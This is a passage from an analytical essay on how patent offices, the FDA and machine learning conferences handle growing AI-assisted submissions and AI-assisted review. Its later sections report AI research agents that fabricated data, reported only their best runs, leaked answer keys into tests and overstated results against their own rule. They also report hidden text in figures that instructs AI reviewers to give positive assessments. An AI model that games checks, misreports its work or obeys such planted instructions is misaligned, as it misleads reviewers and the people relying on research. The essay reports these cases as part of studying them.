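| Long reference lists | $200 above 50 references, $500 above 100, $800 above 200 | January 2025 |
| Late continuations | $2,700 if filed more than six years after the earliest application, $4,000 after nine | January 2025 |
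| Streamlined Claim Set Pilot | Earlier examination for applications with at most ten claims, only one of them independent | October 2025 |
| Automated Search Pilot (ASAP!) | An AI search before examination, for a fee of about $450 | October 2025 |

The charge for extra claims resembles the fee that Achim recommends because it rises with the amount the reviewer has to check. An applicant who uses a chatbot to turn one claim into forty now pays $4,000 for the last twenty.

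The reference fee is much weaker. Applicants must tell the office about relevant earlier documents they know of, and a court may refuse to enforce a patent if they deliberately hid one, so lawyers tend to list everything. Spending five minutes on each of 201 references would take an examiner almost 17 hours, close to the average of 19 for the entire application. The applicant pays $800 to list that many, or about $4 a reference. The money helps only if the office uses it to give examiners more time.

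A continuation is a new application that reuses an earlier description and filing date but makes different claims. A company can keep one pending for years and then write claims to fit whatever its competitors have started selling. The new fee depends on when a continuation is filed, not how many a company files, so a company that uses AI to draft ten continuations in the first five years doesn't pay it.

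Patent families can grow extremely large without AI. Gilbert Hyatt, a Nevada inventor, filed nearly 400 applications, mostly in 1995, that eventually contained about 115,000 claims. He has sued over a once-secret program, now closed, in which examiners flagged applications that seemed frivolous. In January 2026 the patent office denied that its new study of sprawling patent families had revived the program, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Says Quality-Control Measures Aren’t Weaponization* (2026). Extra scrutiny for huge families makes sense, but applicants can't contest a secret flag or change their behavior to avoid it, as they can with a published fee or limit.

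The effect of these fees on examination is unknown. Counting applications can't measure it, because the fees target what each application contains. Applicants also had a reason to file continuations just before the January deadline, so comparing the months before and after it would exaggerate the fee's effect.

### Smaller claims and earlier searches

The Streamlined Claim Set Pilot lets an applicant with 20 claims move ahead in the queue by cutting them to ten. This should reduce the examiner's work, but other applicants wait slightly longer. Volunteers probably have simpler inventions than average, so faster examinations would not prove that the claim limit saved time. The office would learn more about the limit's effect if it chose among volunteers by lottery and compared those it accepted with those it turned away.

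In the ASAP! pilot, a program searches for earlier inventions and sends the applicant up to ten documents before an examiner starts work. The applicant can ignore them, narrow the claims or withdraw. Each withdrawal saves an examiner about 19 hours. If 5% of 1,600 participants withdrew, the patent office would save about 1,500 hours, less the time spent running the pilot. But an applicant who files in bulk and hopes examiners will miss earlier inventions has no reason to pay for the search.

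AI-first triage would solve that problem by running a search on every application and using the result to decide how much time an examiner gives it. But if the office gave less time to applications where the program found nothing, examiners would probably grant more of them, including some for inventions already disclosed in documents the program missed. Examiners granted more applications when promotions cut the time they had for each one. It would be safer to spend less time on applications where the program finds an obvious match, which an examiner can confirm quickly, and keep the full hours for the rest.

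### China's abnormal applications

China's patent office faced a much larger flood of applications, which began long before generative AI. Local governments paid people to file, sometimes more than the cost of filing, and patents also helped companies qualify for tax breaks. In the approval game, these incentives gave even a worthless application a positive expected profit.

In January 2021 the national office told local governments to stop subsidizing patent applications by June and granted patents by 2025. It also began sending them lists of "abnormal" applications, such as those that were near-copies, contained fabricated data, or came from applicants who filed more inventions than they could plausibly have made. It listed 815,000 of these in 2021, equal to about 16% of that year's applications, and reported that applicants withdrew more than 90% of those in the first three batches. Some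 of the withdrawn applications may have had merit, because an applicant threatened with penalties may find it easier to withdraw than to argue.

Filings barely fell. The clearest case is utility models, a type of patent for simple inventions that China grants after a brief check.

| Year | Utility model applications | Utility models granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.93 million | 2.38 million |
| 2021 | 2.85 million | 3.12 million |
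| 2022 | 2.95 million | 2.80 million |
| 2023 | 3.06 million | 2.09 million |

Applications fell by less than 3% in 2021 and passed their old level by 2022. Grants fell by a third between 2021 and 2023. The most likely explanation is that examiners became stricter while many of the rewards for filing, including the tax breaks, remained. The campaign probably prevented many false approvals, but the office still had to receive and sort three million applications a year. Filings might have grown faster without the campaign, but the totals can't show by how much.

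The Chinese government could withdraw its subsidies, but no patent office can make AI writing tools more expensive, so offices would have to rely more on fees, limits and faster checking. China's rules on abnormal applications, revised in 2024, cover inventions that a computer generated mainly at random. An examiner can apply that rule to a batch of meaningless designs, but will find it much harder to apply to a single plausible invention that a chatbot wrote.

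## Drug regulation: more data per trial, fewer trials required

A company that wants to sell a drug has to treat patients and record what happens to them, whereas a patent applicant may describe an experiment nobody has run. AI can help find suitable patients, but it can't treat them or speed up their illness. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) cites estimates that a pivotal trial, the large late-stage study that is the main basis for an approval, costs $30 million to $150 million. A trial that tests whether a heart drug prevents deaths over three years takes at least three years, however quickly the company analyzes the results.

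Most of the desk work around a trial has become cheaper, including reports, statistical analyses, literature reviews, simulations and searches of patient records. Some of this work can replace patients in a trial. M. Khair ElZarrad, a former head of medical policy at the FDA's drug center, sees companies using AI more often to simulate control groups in rare-disease trials (Borfitz 2026, *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI*). Instead of giving some patients a placebo, the company estimates how patients would have fared without the drug.

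When a disease has only a few hundred patients, a control group built from hospital records may be the only practical option. But a company with records from three hospitals, five date ranges and four definitions of a comparable patient could build 60 control groups and report the one that makes its drug look best. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (June 2026) lets a control group from outside the trial support approval if, among other conditions, it closely resembles the treated patients and the benefit is too large for bias to explain fully. Requiring a benefit that large is a good defense, because picking among 60 control groups can improve a result but will rarely make a useless drug look dramatically effective.

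### Six million data points

The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development has tracked how much data companies collect in phase III trials, the late-stage trials that usually serve as pivotal trials. A data point is a single recorded value, such as a blood pressure reading or an answer on a questionnaire. The figures in the table come from Galuchie and Smith (2025), *TransCelerate and Tufts CSDD Uncover Opportunities to Rethink Data Collection*.

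| Year | Average data points per phase III trial | Growth per year since the previous figure | Procedures that support no main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 929,203 | – | 23.6% |
| 2020 | 3,560,201 | 18% | 22.7% |
| 2025 | 5,957,122 | 11% | 16.2% |

The 2025 figures come from 105 trial protocols supplied by 14 drug companies. About 62 of the trials were phase III, and a quarter of the 105 concerned cancer. The averages depend on the mix of trials, because a trial with twice as many patients produces about twice as much data.

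Generative AI can't explain most of this growth. Growth was fastest before 2020, and the companies submitted the latest data in 2024, so they must have designed many of these trials before ChatGPT existed.

The preprint on the same study, *Insights Informing Strategies for Optimizing the Collection of Clinical Trial Data*, puts nearly a third of all procedures in categories that companies might be able to cut. Some of these are "non-core" procedures, which serve exploratory aims, minor endpoints or no stated aim, and which make up 16.2% of procedures in phase III trials. The rest are useful measurements, such as blood tests, that the trials' designers thought they had repeated more often than necessary.

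Much of the data from non-core procedures reaches regulators. Companies included the data from 74% of non-core procedures in the clinical study report, the document that describes a trial's methods and results. They discussed the data from 46.5% of non-core procedures in the report's main text.

### Who wanted the data?

Companies said regulators had requested only 3.1% of the non-core procedures in phase III trials, or about one in 200 of all procedures. They cited safety as the reason for 21.4% of the non-core procedures, possible future use for 18.8% and exploratory research for 15.9%. Another 10.9% were meant to set the drug apart from its competitors or to persuade insurers to pay for it.

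These answers probably understate regulators' influence. A company that expects the FDA to ask about liver damage may order extra liver tests before anyone requests them, and record the reason as safety. The incentive is strong. Adding a $100 test for each of 1,000 patients costs $100,000, which is worth spending if there is more than a one in a thousand chance that leaving the test out would force the company to run another $100 million trial.

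Non-core procedures also produce too little data to explain the growth. They account for 11.4% of each phase III participant's data points, or about 680,000 of the six million. The average trial gained 2.4 million data points between 2020 and 2025, so even if all the non-core ones were new, they would make up only 28% of the increase. The preprint attributes up to 17.1% of data points to unnecessary repetition, and adding these would raise the maximum to about 70%. At least about 30% of the growth therefore came from measurements that the companies considered necessary.

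The study doesn't show how many of those necessary measurements regulators demanded. One clue is that "standard or required" procedures rose from 26.5% to 35.2% of the phase III total between 2020 and 2025. But this category combines legal requirements, such as informed consent, with routine practice, such as asking which other medicines a patient takes.

Regulators have formally advised companies to collect less data. Galuchie and Smith list several international guidelines issued since 2020 that encourage companies to gather only what a trial needs. In *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), the FDA complains that some companies have sent more manufacturing data than it needs before a drug's first test in people, and estimates that they could save 6 to 12 months by leaving out the excess. Companies seem to have chosen much of the growth in data themselves,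 partly in case a regulator asks questions later.

### Evidence that an AI model produced

The FDA's draft framework *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, published in January 2025, sets out seven steps for deciding when to trust an AI model's output. The company using the model carries out most of this work.

The company first states the question it wants to answer. Suppose a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and the company wants to know which trial participants can safely go home after a dose. The company then defines the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will inform the decision. Here the model would use each participant's characteristics and laboratory results to select who can skip a day of hospital monitoring.

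Next, the company assesses the risk, which depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Both are high in this case, because a participant whom the model wrongly sends home could have the reaction there. A model that checks how full each drug vial is would carry less risk if staff also measured a sample of vials before release.

In the remaining steps, the company writes a plan to test the model, carries it out, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for its purpose. A riskier use requires more detailed evidence about the training data and how the model performs on data not used to train it. If the results are poor, the company can improve the model, add other evidence so that it relies less on the model, or give up on that use.

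Matching the required evidence to a model's risk saves reviewers from reading long validation reports for models that matter little. A chatbot can write a convincing test plan in minutes. Good performance on data the model hasn't seen is harder to produce, but reviewers may have to take the company's word that the data are new to the model.

The framework covers only models that support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, as Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* notes. It doesn't apply to a company that uses AI only to write its application, so it doesn't limit how much text reviewers receive.

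The framework is still a draft, and *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a guide that the software company IntuitionLabs updated in October, describes it as nonbinding. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly issued ten principles for using AI in drug development. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that they call for attention to risk throughout a product's life and adherence to current AI standards. The principles add European agreement and a wider scope, but no specific test that a model has to pass. ElZarrad thinks principles are the better approach because detailed guidance can't keep up with the science.

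### One pivotal trial instead of two

While the FDA was drafting these requirements for AI models, its leaders relaxed its most expensive requirement, which was generally two successful pivotal trials. A 1997 law already allowed the agency to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, meaning other support for the result. In February 2026, Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its center for vaccines and other biological products, announced in the New England Journal of Medicine that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default.

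Prasad and Makary accept that useless drugs are far less likely to pass two trials than one. They argue that this protection mattered more when companies knew little about how their drugs worked. Today a company can often show that a drug reaches its target in the body and changes the expected biological measurements. Their example is imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts, and that later visibly lowered national death rates. But they chose imatinib knowing that it had succeeded, so a fair test of their argument would also include drugs that had an equally convincing biological explanation and failed.

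They also expect the change to save companies money and years of work, and to make better use of "finite reviewer time." Reviewers could concentrate on whether the one trial measures the right outcome and compares the drug with the best current treatment. Doctors may learn little about whether to prescribe a new drug from two trials that both compare it with an outdated treatment.

The FDA already approved most new drugs on the basis of one trial. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* cites a count by the research firm AgencyIQ showing that 66% of the new drugs approved by the FDA's drug center in 2024 relied on a single trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that one was the most common number of supporting studies from 2017 onward. Cancer researchers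 have relied on single trials for decades, so the new one-trial default matters most for psychiatric, metabolic and immune conditions, where the FDA has usually wanted two.

This also limits how much reviewer time the change can save. Suppose an application takes 2,000 hours to review with two trials and 1,500 with one. If two-thirds of applications already have one trial, reviewing the rest with one trial would save about 10% of all review hours. An 11% rise in applications would cancel that saving, and Prasad and Makary expect "a surge in drug development." Reviewers may also need extra hours to judge the confirmatory evidence.

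### Objections to the change

Some critics objected mainly to how the agency made the decision. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly run the drug center, said officials handed him a press release that attributed to him a quotation he had not written (BioSpace, *‘Just Agree to It’*). He left the agency, partly over the one-trial plan. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official, asked whom Makary and Prasad had consulted and what data they had used (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Robert Califf, a former commissioner, considered the factors they listed reasonable but thought their article was too short to set out a policy.

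*FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen's *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, questions whether the FDA applies any standard consistently. In March 2026, the agency approved a treatment for a rare brain condition based on published case reports and its own literature review. In the previous eight months, it had rejected or refused to consider about 20 drugs for rare diseases.

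Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, said in BioSpace that for common conditions such as diabetes, even one large trial may not reveal all of a drug's benefits and risks. Suppose a side effect occurs in one patient in 2,000. A trial that gives the drug to 2,000 people has a 37% chance of recording no cases, compared with 14% for two such trials together. If five million people then take the drug, about 2,500 will have the side effect.

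Makary had argued earlier that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. That is correct if the single trial is large enough. Califf said that the big heart trials he worked on as an academic essentially met the statistical standard of two. But enlarging a trial doesn't correct flaws in its design. If patients can guess from a side effect that they are taking the real drug, and report feeling better as a result, enrolling twice as many only makes the false benefit look more certain. A second trial with a different design might expose the problem.

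### From an article to a draft guidance

Both authors soon left the agency, first Prasad and then Makary, who resigned in May 2026. Turow (2026) warned in *FDA Leadership Upheaval* that the FDA might go back to requiring two trials in most cases, but a government spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that Makary's reforms "continue to move forward" (*Makary’s FDA reforms ‘continue to move forward’ despite leadership turmoil*).

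In June the agency put the one-trial approach into the draft guidance on effectiveness. The draft is not binding, and public comments were due by September 22. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, reports that Makary's temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, told a member of Congress in July that two other journal articles by Makary and Prasad did not represent FDA policy. She had not asked about the one-trial article. Diamantas has since resigned too. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that Sara Brenner is taking over temporarily after the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent job. Whoever ends up leading the agency could still change the draft.

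The draft is stricter than the article. Prasad and Makary listed animal studies, biological explanations and patient records as possible confirmatory evidence. Under the draft, the FDA generally expects strong confirmatory evidence to come from other controlled trials, for example of the same drug in a closely related disease. Without such evidence, the company's single trial has to be "highly persuasive." It should usually enroll a broad range of patients at several sites, measure an outcome that matters to them, such as survival, and lose track of very few participants. Results from early testing can then be enough to confirm it.

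The FDA may also want a stricter statistical threshold when a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial. Suppose trials have 80% power and a useless drug has the usual 2.5% chance of passing. About 3% of successful trials are false positives if half of all tested drugs work, but 22% are if only one in ten works. To get that back to 3%, the FDA would have to reduce a useless drug's chance of passing to about 0.3%, and companies would need larger trials to keep the same power.

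The preference for related trials matters more as AI improves. A chatbot can write a plausible account of how a drug works, and a program can search patient records until it finds a group that seems to benefit. If the FDA readily accepted such material, companies could replace a $100 million trial with evidence that costs them almost nothing. Neither method can produce a controlled trial in a related disease. The draft still allows some weaker evidence, including patient registries in suitable cases.

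Changing the default also changes who has to justify the number of trials. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that companies used to need a reason for running only one trial, whereas now the agency would have to tell them that they need a second. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) likewise suggests that the FDA may now have to justify requiring a second trial. Overloaded patent examiners and appeals judges more often made whichever decision took the least work to justify. If drug reviewers behave the same way, they will ask for a second trial less often when they are busy, even for drugs that need one.

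### Elsa

In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a generative AI tool to help its staff summarize documents, search the literature and draft text. By May 2026 the agency had begun connecting Elsa to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of its data sources. At a conference that month, officials said that staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review, and that AI had greatly reduced that time (Turow, *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*). The agency wants AI to produce in minutes analyses that used to take weeks or months.

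If Elsa cut the time spent gathering information by four-fifths and created no new work, the same staff could complete two-thirds more reviews. But the officials did not compare reviews done with and without Elsa, and no outside group appears to have done so. Their only accuracy figure, 98%, was for removing confidential passages from documents before public release. In a file with 500 such passages, that could mean ten mistakes, any of which might reveal a trade secret.

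In July 2025, CNN reported complaints from FDA staff that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones, so they had to check all its answers. Makary replied that using it was optional. Those complaints concerned an early version, and the agency has since built a system to test AI output against its own data. Steven Musser, a senior FDA scientist, described a more lasting weakness at the conference. An AI tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without accounting for which studies were better. He also said that answers can vary from one query to the next.

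Connecting the agency's databases creates another risk. The FDA is not allowed to use one company's confidential application to help it review a competitor's. A tool that searches every database could make it easy to do this by accident, which was hard when the systems were separate and awkward to use. Officials say that Elsa doesn't learn from companies' submissions and that they can trace where its answers come from.

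Vid Desai, a former chief information officer at the FDA, told the panel Borfitz covered that submissions had doubled in 20 years and that their volume and complexity were growing faster than AI's ability to help. Companies have begun running their applications through AI before filing. This should remove careless mistakes and spare reviewers some work, but it could teach companies which weaknesses an AI checker tends to miss.

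### Has the FDA raised its demands?

The answer depends on the kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Has AI made it much cheaper? | Change in what the FDA asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Second pivotal trial | No | Lower: no longer the default |
| The remaining pivotal trial | No | Higher in the draft, if confirmatory evidence is weak |
| Confirmatory evidence | Partly | More important, with related trials preferred |
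| Output of AI models | Yes | Higher in the draft, according to risk |
| Early manufacturing data | Partly, mainly the paperwork | Lower: companies should send less |
| Text written with AI | Yes | No new demand |

The FDA's stricter requirements for AI models are well targeted because they apply to evidence that has become easy to produce and increase with the harm a mistake could do. Asking for less manufacturing data is also sensible if reviewers weren't using it. Dropping the second trial is harder to defend as a response to evidence becoming easier to produce. A second trial is one of the few kinds of support for a drug that AI can't imitate, and a company that privately doubts its drug has good reason to avoid running one. The agency's leaders presented the change as a response to better biology and high development costs, not to AI. Whether it leads to more false approvals will depend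 largely on how firmly reviewers insist on strong confirmatory evidence.

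## Tests of AI-assisted checking

Machine learning conferences have provided better evidence of what AI adds to review capacity than the FDA has for Elsa, because many publish their reviews and some have run experiments.

Conferences have also tried to keep up by recruiting more people. Submissions to ICLR rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, and its list of reviewers more than doubled in the first year that it required authors to review. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the requirement did not cover area chairs, who weigh each paper's reviews and help decide whether to accept it. The number of area chairs grew by only 31.9%, so their average load rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1.

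### AI-written reviews at ICLR

Each ICLR reviewer had two weeks to assess five papers for the 2026 meeting, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist who had submitted a paper, suspected that a chatbot had written some of his reviews and offered a bounty for an analysis of the whole conference. Pangram, whose detector Shah and Levy later used on court complaints, took up the offer and used its software to sort about 75,800 reviews into five categories, from fully human-written through three degrees of AI editing to fully AI-generated. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that the software classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some use of AI.

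False alarms can explain very little of this. Pangram ran the same software on more than 10,000 reviews written for the 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed. It labeled 12 of them as AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated. With none of the 10,000 wrongly labeled as fully AI-generated, the true rate of that error is unlikely to be above 3 in 10,000, which would account for about 23 of the 15,899. Pangram sells AI detection and urges conferences to use it, but the old reviews are a fair test.

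These labels don't show how reviewers used the AI. Someone who read a paper closely and had a chatbot turn rough notes into prose might get the same label as someone who uploaded the paper and copied the answer. Emi argues that many reviewers also let AI judge the papers. If they had used it only for wording, AI-written reviews should have the same average score as human ones, but the AI-written reviews averaged 4.4 and the human ones 4.1. This is suggestive, though reviewers in a hurry may be more lenient whether or not they use a chatbot. Comparing AI and human reviews of the same papers would at least rule out differences between the papers as the cause.

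The AI-written reviews were also longer, and Emi found that they often asked for experiments much like those already in the paper. One author reported a review with 40 AI-generated questions. If each question takes an hour to answer, a reviewer who spent a minute on the review has given the author 40 hours of work. AI makes it easier to demand evidence as well as to produce it, and ICLR reviewers face no penalty for demanding more.

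ICLR holds reviewers responsible for anything a chatbot writes for them and requires them to disclose that they used one. It won't penalize anyone on a detector's score alone, and asks authors to look for other evidence, such as false claims about the paper. But an author who gets a generous AI review has little reason to report it, as Plagiarism Today notes.

The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi cites, says that judging whether an AI-written review is any good takes an area chair about as much work as reviewing the paper. If so, AI reviews save the institution time only if it is willing to trust them without checking.

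### Trials of AI feedback and AI reviewers

AI can also help people write better reviews without replacing them. In a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues offered AI feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. A program looked for vague comments, misreadings of the paper and rude remarks, and suggested improvements that reviewers could ignore. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. Researchers who didn't know which versions had been revised found the revised ones more informative.

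Because the program chose at random which reviews got feedback, the feedback almost certainly caused the improvement. But the trial measured how clear and specific the reviews were, and a clear review can still miss a fatal error. Revising also took reviewers extra time, and the feedback did not let the conference handle more papers.

Other experiments let AI do the reviewing. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first conference at which AI agents were both the main authors and the reviewers, with people as co-authors and co-reviewers. MoltJournal, a newer preprint server, requires agents to write reviews that an editor considers adequate before they can publish. According to *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), the server draws reviewers from different families of AI models where it can, so that they are less likely to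 share blind spots. Requiring agents to review before they publish automatically keeps the number of reviews in step with submissions, but whether the reviews are right remains an open question.

### Reading the paper or running the code

The most detailed evidence on that comes from the experiment, mentioned earlier, in which 936 AI agents wrote 936 studies. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues ran it for twelve weeks in 35 laboratories. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), people supplied the computers, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies trained or tested small language models, so another agent could check any result by running the code.

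In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. At that price, all of ICLR's 75,800 reviews would cost under $3,000.

The journal's referees read only the text of each paper. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11. They then read corrected versions of the same drafts and raised the same objection to 10 of those. If half of a journal's submissions had such a flaw, an objection from these referees would raise the chance that a paper was flawed from 50% to 52%.

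The referees misjudged the corrected drafts because those drafts openly described the limitation, and the referees repeated it as a criticism. A journal that relied on these referees would teach authors not to disclose weaknesses.

Agents did much better when they examined the code. During an outage that stopped the referees, the agent serving as editor read the code behind three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that the answers had leaked into its test. Removing the leak lowered the measured accuracy from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

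A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into short programs and ran them on the authors' data. The paper's main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. The text-only referees were therefore a reasonable source of possible problems, provided that something else tested them. The tests took computer time and saved authors from answering criticisms that came to nothing.

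A paper can reach a wrong conclusion even when its code works. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed, although a small study can easily miss a real one. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) found the same weakness among five AI-written drafts. A reviewer reran the code and reproduced the reported numbers every time, yet four of the drafts needed major revision. For one draft, the AI agent that wrote it had planned a control in which it scrambled the information under study. The scrambled version changed the results as much as the real one, so the information itself may have contributed nothing. The agent still reported the improvement in the abstract, ignoring a rule it had written for such cases before it saw the results.

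Researchers could run many of these checks before they submit. Torres cites the political scientist Carlisle Rainey, who wants researchers to use coding agents at least to look for errors. In one of his examples, an author intends a variance of 2 but writes a formula that the software interprets as a standard deviation of 2. Referees almost never catch this kind of error because few read the code.

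### Invented data and hidden attempts

Rerunning code is a weak defense against fabrication. If an author invents a spreadsheet, the code will reproduce the paper's numbers from it perfectly.

EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports a test of nine AI research agents in which 114 of the 135 papers they produced had integrity defects. Only three agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. Library Learning Space describes an earlier study in which Nihar Shah and colleagues found that two tools, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, both made up data and reported only the best of several experiment runs. The researchers needed a lot of detective work to discover this.

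Automated review doesn't reliably stop flawed papers written by AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which automated review passed only 10 of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems, yet human reviewers still found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

A record of how the paper came about would help more than a closer reading of it. In the 936-agent experiment, the agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. A journal could ask for the full log of an AI system's runs, which would show if an author made 20 attempts and reported one. Software can keep such a log automatically, and another program can search it. The log would be stronger evidence if it came from the company that ran the model, because an author could delete the failed attempts.

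Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer. Torres describes how the researcher Nick Brown found that figures in published papers contained hidden text instructing AI reviewers to give a positive assessment. Editors can search for known tricks, but a trick that works on a widely used checker can work at every journal that relies on it. A trick that fools one human referee will often fail on the next.

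Detectors of AI-written text assess how the prose was produced, not whether the research is sound. In 2026, NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, ran Pangram on 969 submitted position papers, and 273 of them scored 100%. That score means that every passage contained AI-generated text, but an honest author may still have supplied all the ideas. Dishonest researchers can also describe invented data in their own words, which these detectors aren't designed to catch.

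### Novelty and importance

The evidence for AI checking is thinnest on whether a correct, honest paper has any value. In the 936-agent experiment's often-cited blinded comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies and 202 matched human preprints on a ten-point scale. The agents' studies scored about two points higher on rigor and on whether their claims fit the evidence, but 0.4 points lower on novelty and 0.3 lower on significance.

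Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) presents this as evidence that agents produced more rigorous research than people. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. In addition, the raters were text-only AI judges, and elsewhere in the same experiment all 21 text-only judges failed a simple test that used text with its words scrambled.

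The gap in novelty was much larger in a second comparison, which covered continual learning (teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones). Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. The human papers had all been accepted by leading conferences, which select for novelty, so the gap between agents and ordinary researchers is probably smaller.

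A reviewer has to find the earlier work to judge whether a paper is new. The sociologist René Bekkers tested whether 15 AI search tools could find 48 replications he already knew about, all of research on charitable giving. Torres reports that the best tool found about a third of them and all 15 together found half. A patent office's search program searches different documents, so it could do better or worse.

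An AI's judgment of importance is even harder to test, because people don't agree on what is important. In a pilot that Bichler and Gopal cite, reviewers' scores for manuscript quality were more consistent than their scores for impact. Without an agreed answer, nobody can count an AI judge's mistakes about importance the way the agents' journal counted mistakes about flawed drafts.

Human experts can also misjudge an idea on first impression. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an experiment in which reviewers found a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the advantage disappeared and the finished human projects scored higher. The experiment used older models, but how hard it is to judge an untested idea depends little on which model proposed it.

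*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) compares agents' reviews of their own work with those of human experts. On one project, the expert's main complaint was that the agent had generalized too far from a few experiments, and the agent's own review made a similar point. On the other, the expert couldn't see why what was being studied mattered, while the agent's review noted only that the paper made "a measurement claim." Two projects are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are consistent with AI reviewers being better at judging whether evidence supports a claim than whether the claim matters.

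### Formal proof

A formal proof is the best example of evidence that is hard to produce and easy to check. The author or an AI system writes it in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, rejecting any argument with a gap, however convincing it sounds.

In the approval game, a stricter standard also kept out good products, whereas a proof checker stops nearly every false proof and still passes every correct one. Someone who submits a thousand false proofs uses some computer time, but no reviewer has to read them.

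The checker confirms only the theorem as written. Suppose a formal theorem begins "for every whole number that is both even and odd." No such number exists, so an author can prove the theorem with any conclusion. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

A recent result from OpenAI shows how a mismatch can arise without any trickery. In November 2026, the company published a paper on how fast a computer can multiply two large matrices, or grids of numbers. With the method taught in school, doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by eight, or 2³. The paper gives the best possible exponent as 9/4 instead of 3, so doubling the width multiplies the work by a little under five. Torres points out that the Lean proof covers only methods that never divide, while the theorem in the paper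 allows division. The Lean proof still supports the claim that a method this fast exists, because the theorem also allows methods without division. But proving that no division-free method is faster doesn't by itself rule out a faster one that divides. Mathematicians have to rely on an argument outside the Lean proof for that step.

Even when the statement is exactly right, people may not understand why it is true. Levent Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that many other theorems assume, exists only in Lean. In November 2026, three mathematicians proposed a public project to coordinate the checking, simplify the proof, write a readable version, and work out how it relates to earlier research. Number theorists can build on the theorem before this work is finished, but they can't use the proof's methods on other problems until somebody understands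 them.

A proof checker also does not test whether a theorem has a point. A program could generate a million true statements about sums of large numbers and prove them all. If a mathematics journal required formal proofs, its referees would not have to check each step, but they would still have to decide what deserves publication.

### Where quick checks exist

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The table extends the comparison to other submissions.

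| Claim | Quickest check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement matches the claim |
| A program solves a problem faster | Run it and time it | Whether the test problems are typical |
| A dataset contains a certain pattern | Rerun the analysis | Whether the data are real, and what else the authors tried |
| A court has ruled a certain way | Look up the case | Whether the ruling applies |
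| An invention is new | Search earlier documents | What the search missed |
| A protein binds to a target | Repeat the experiment | Whether it would help a patient |
| A drug prevents deaths | Treat more patients | Effects too rare or too slow to appear in the trial |
| A witness is telling the truth | None | Nearly everything |

The checks near the top of the table take seconds or minutes of computer time. An institution that handles such claims can sensibly demand more evidence, as long as a program can check it. Near the bottom, AI can help reviewers navigate a file, but it can't determine whether the events in the file happened.

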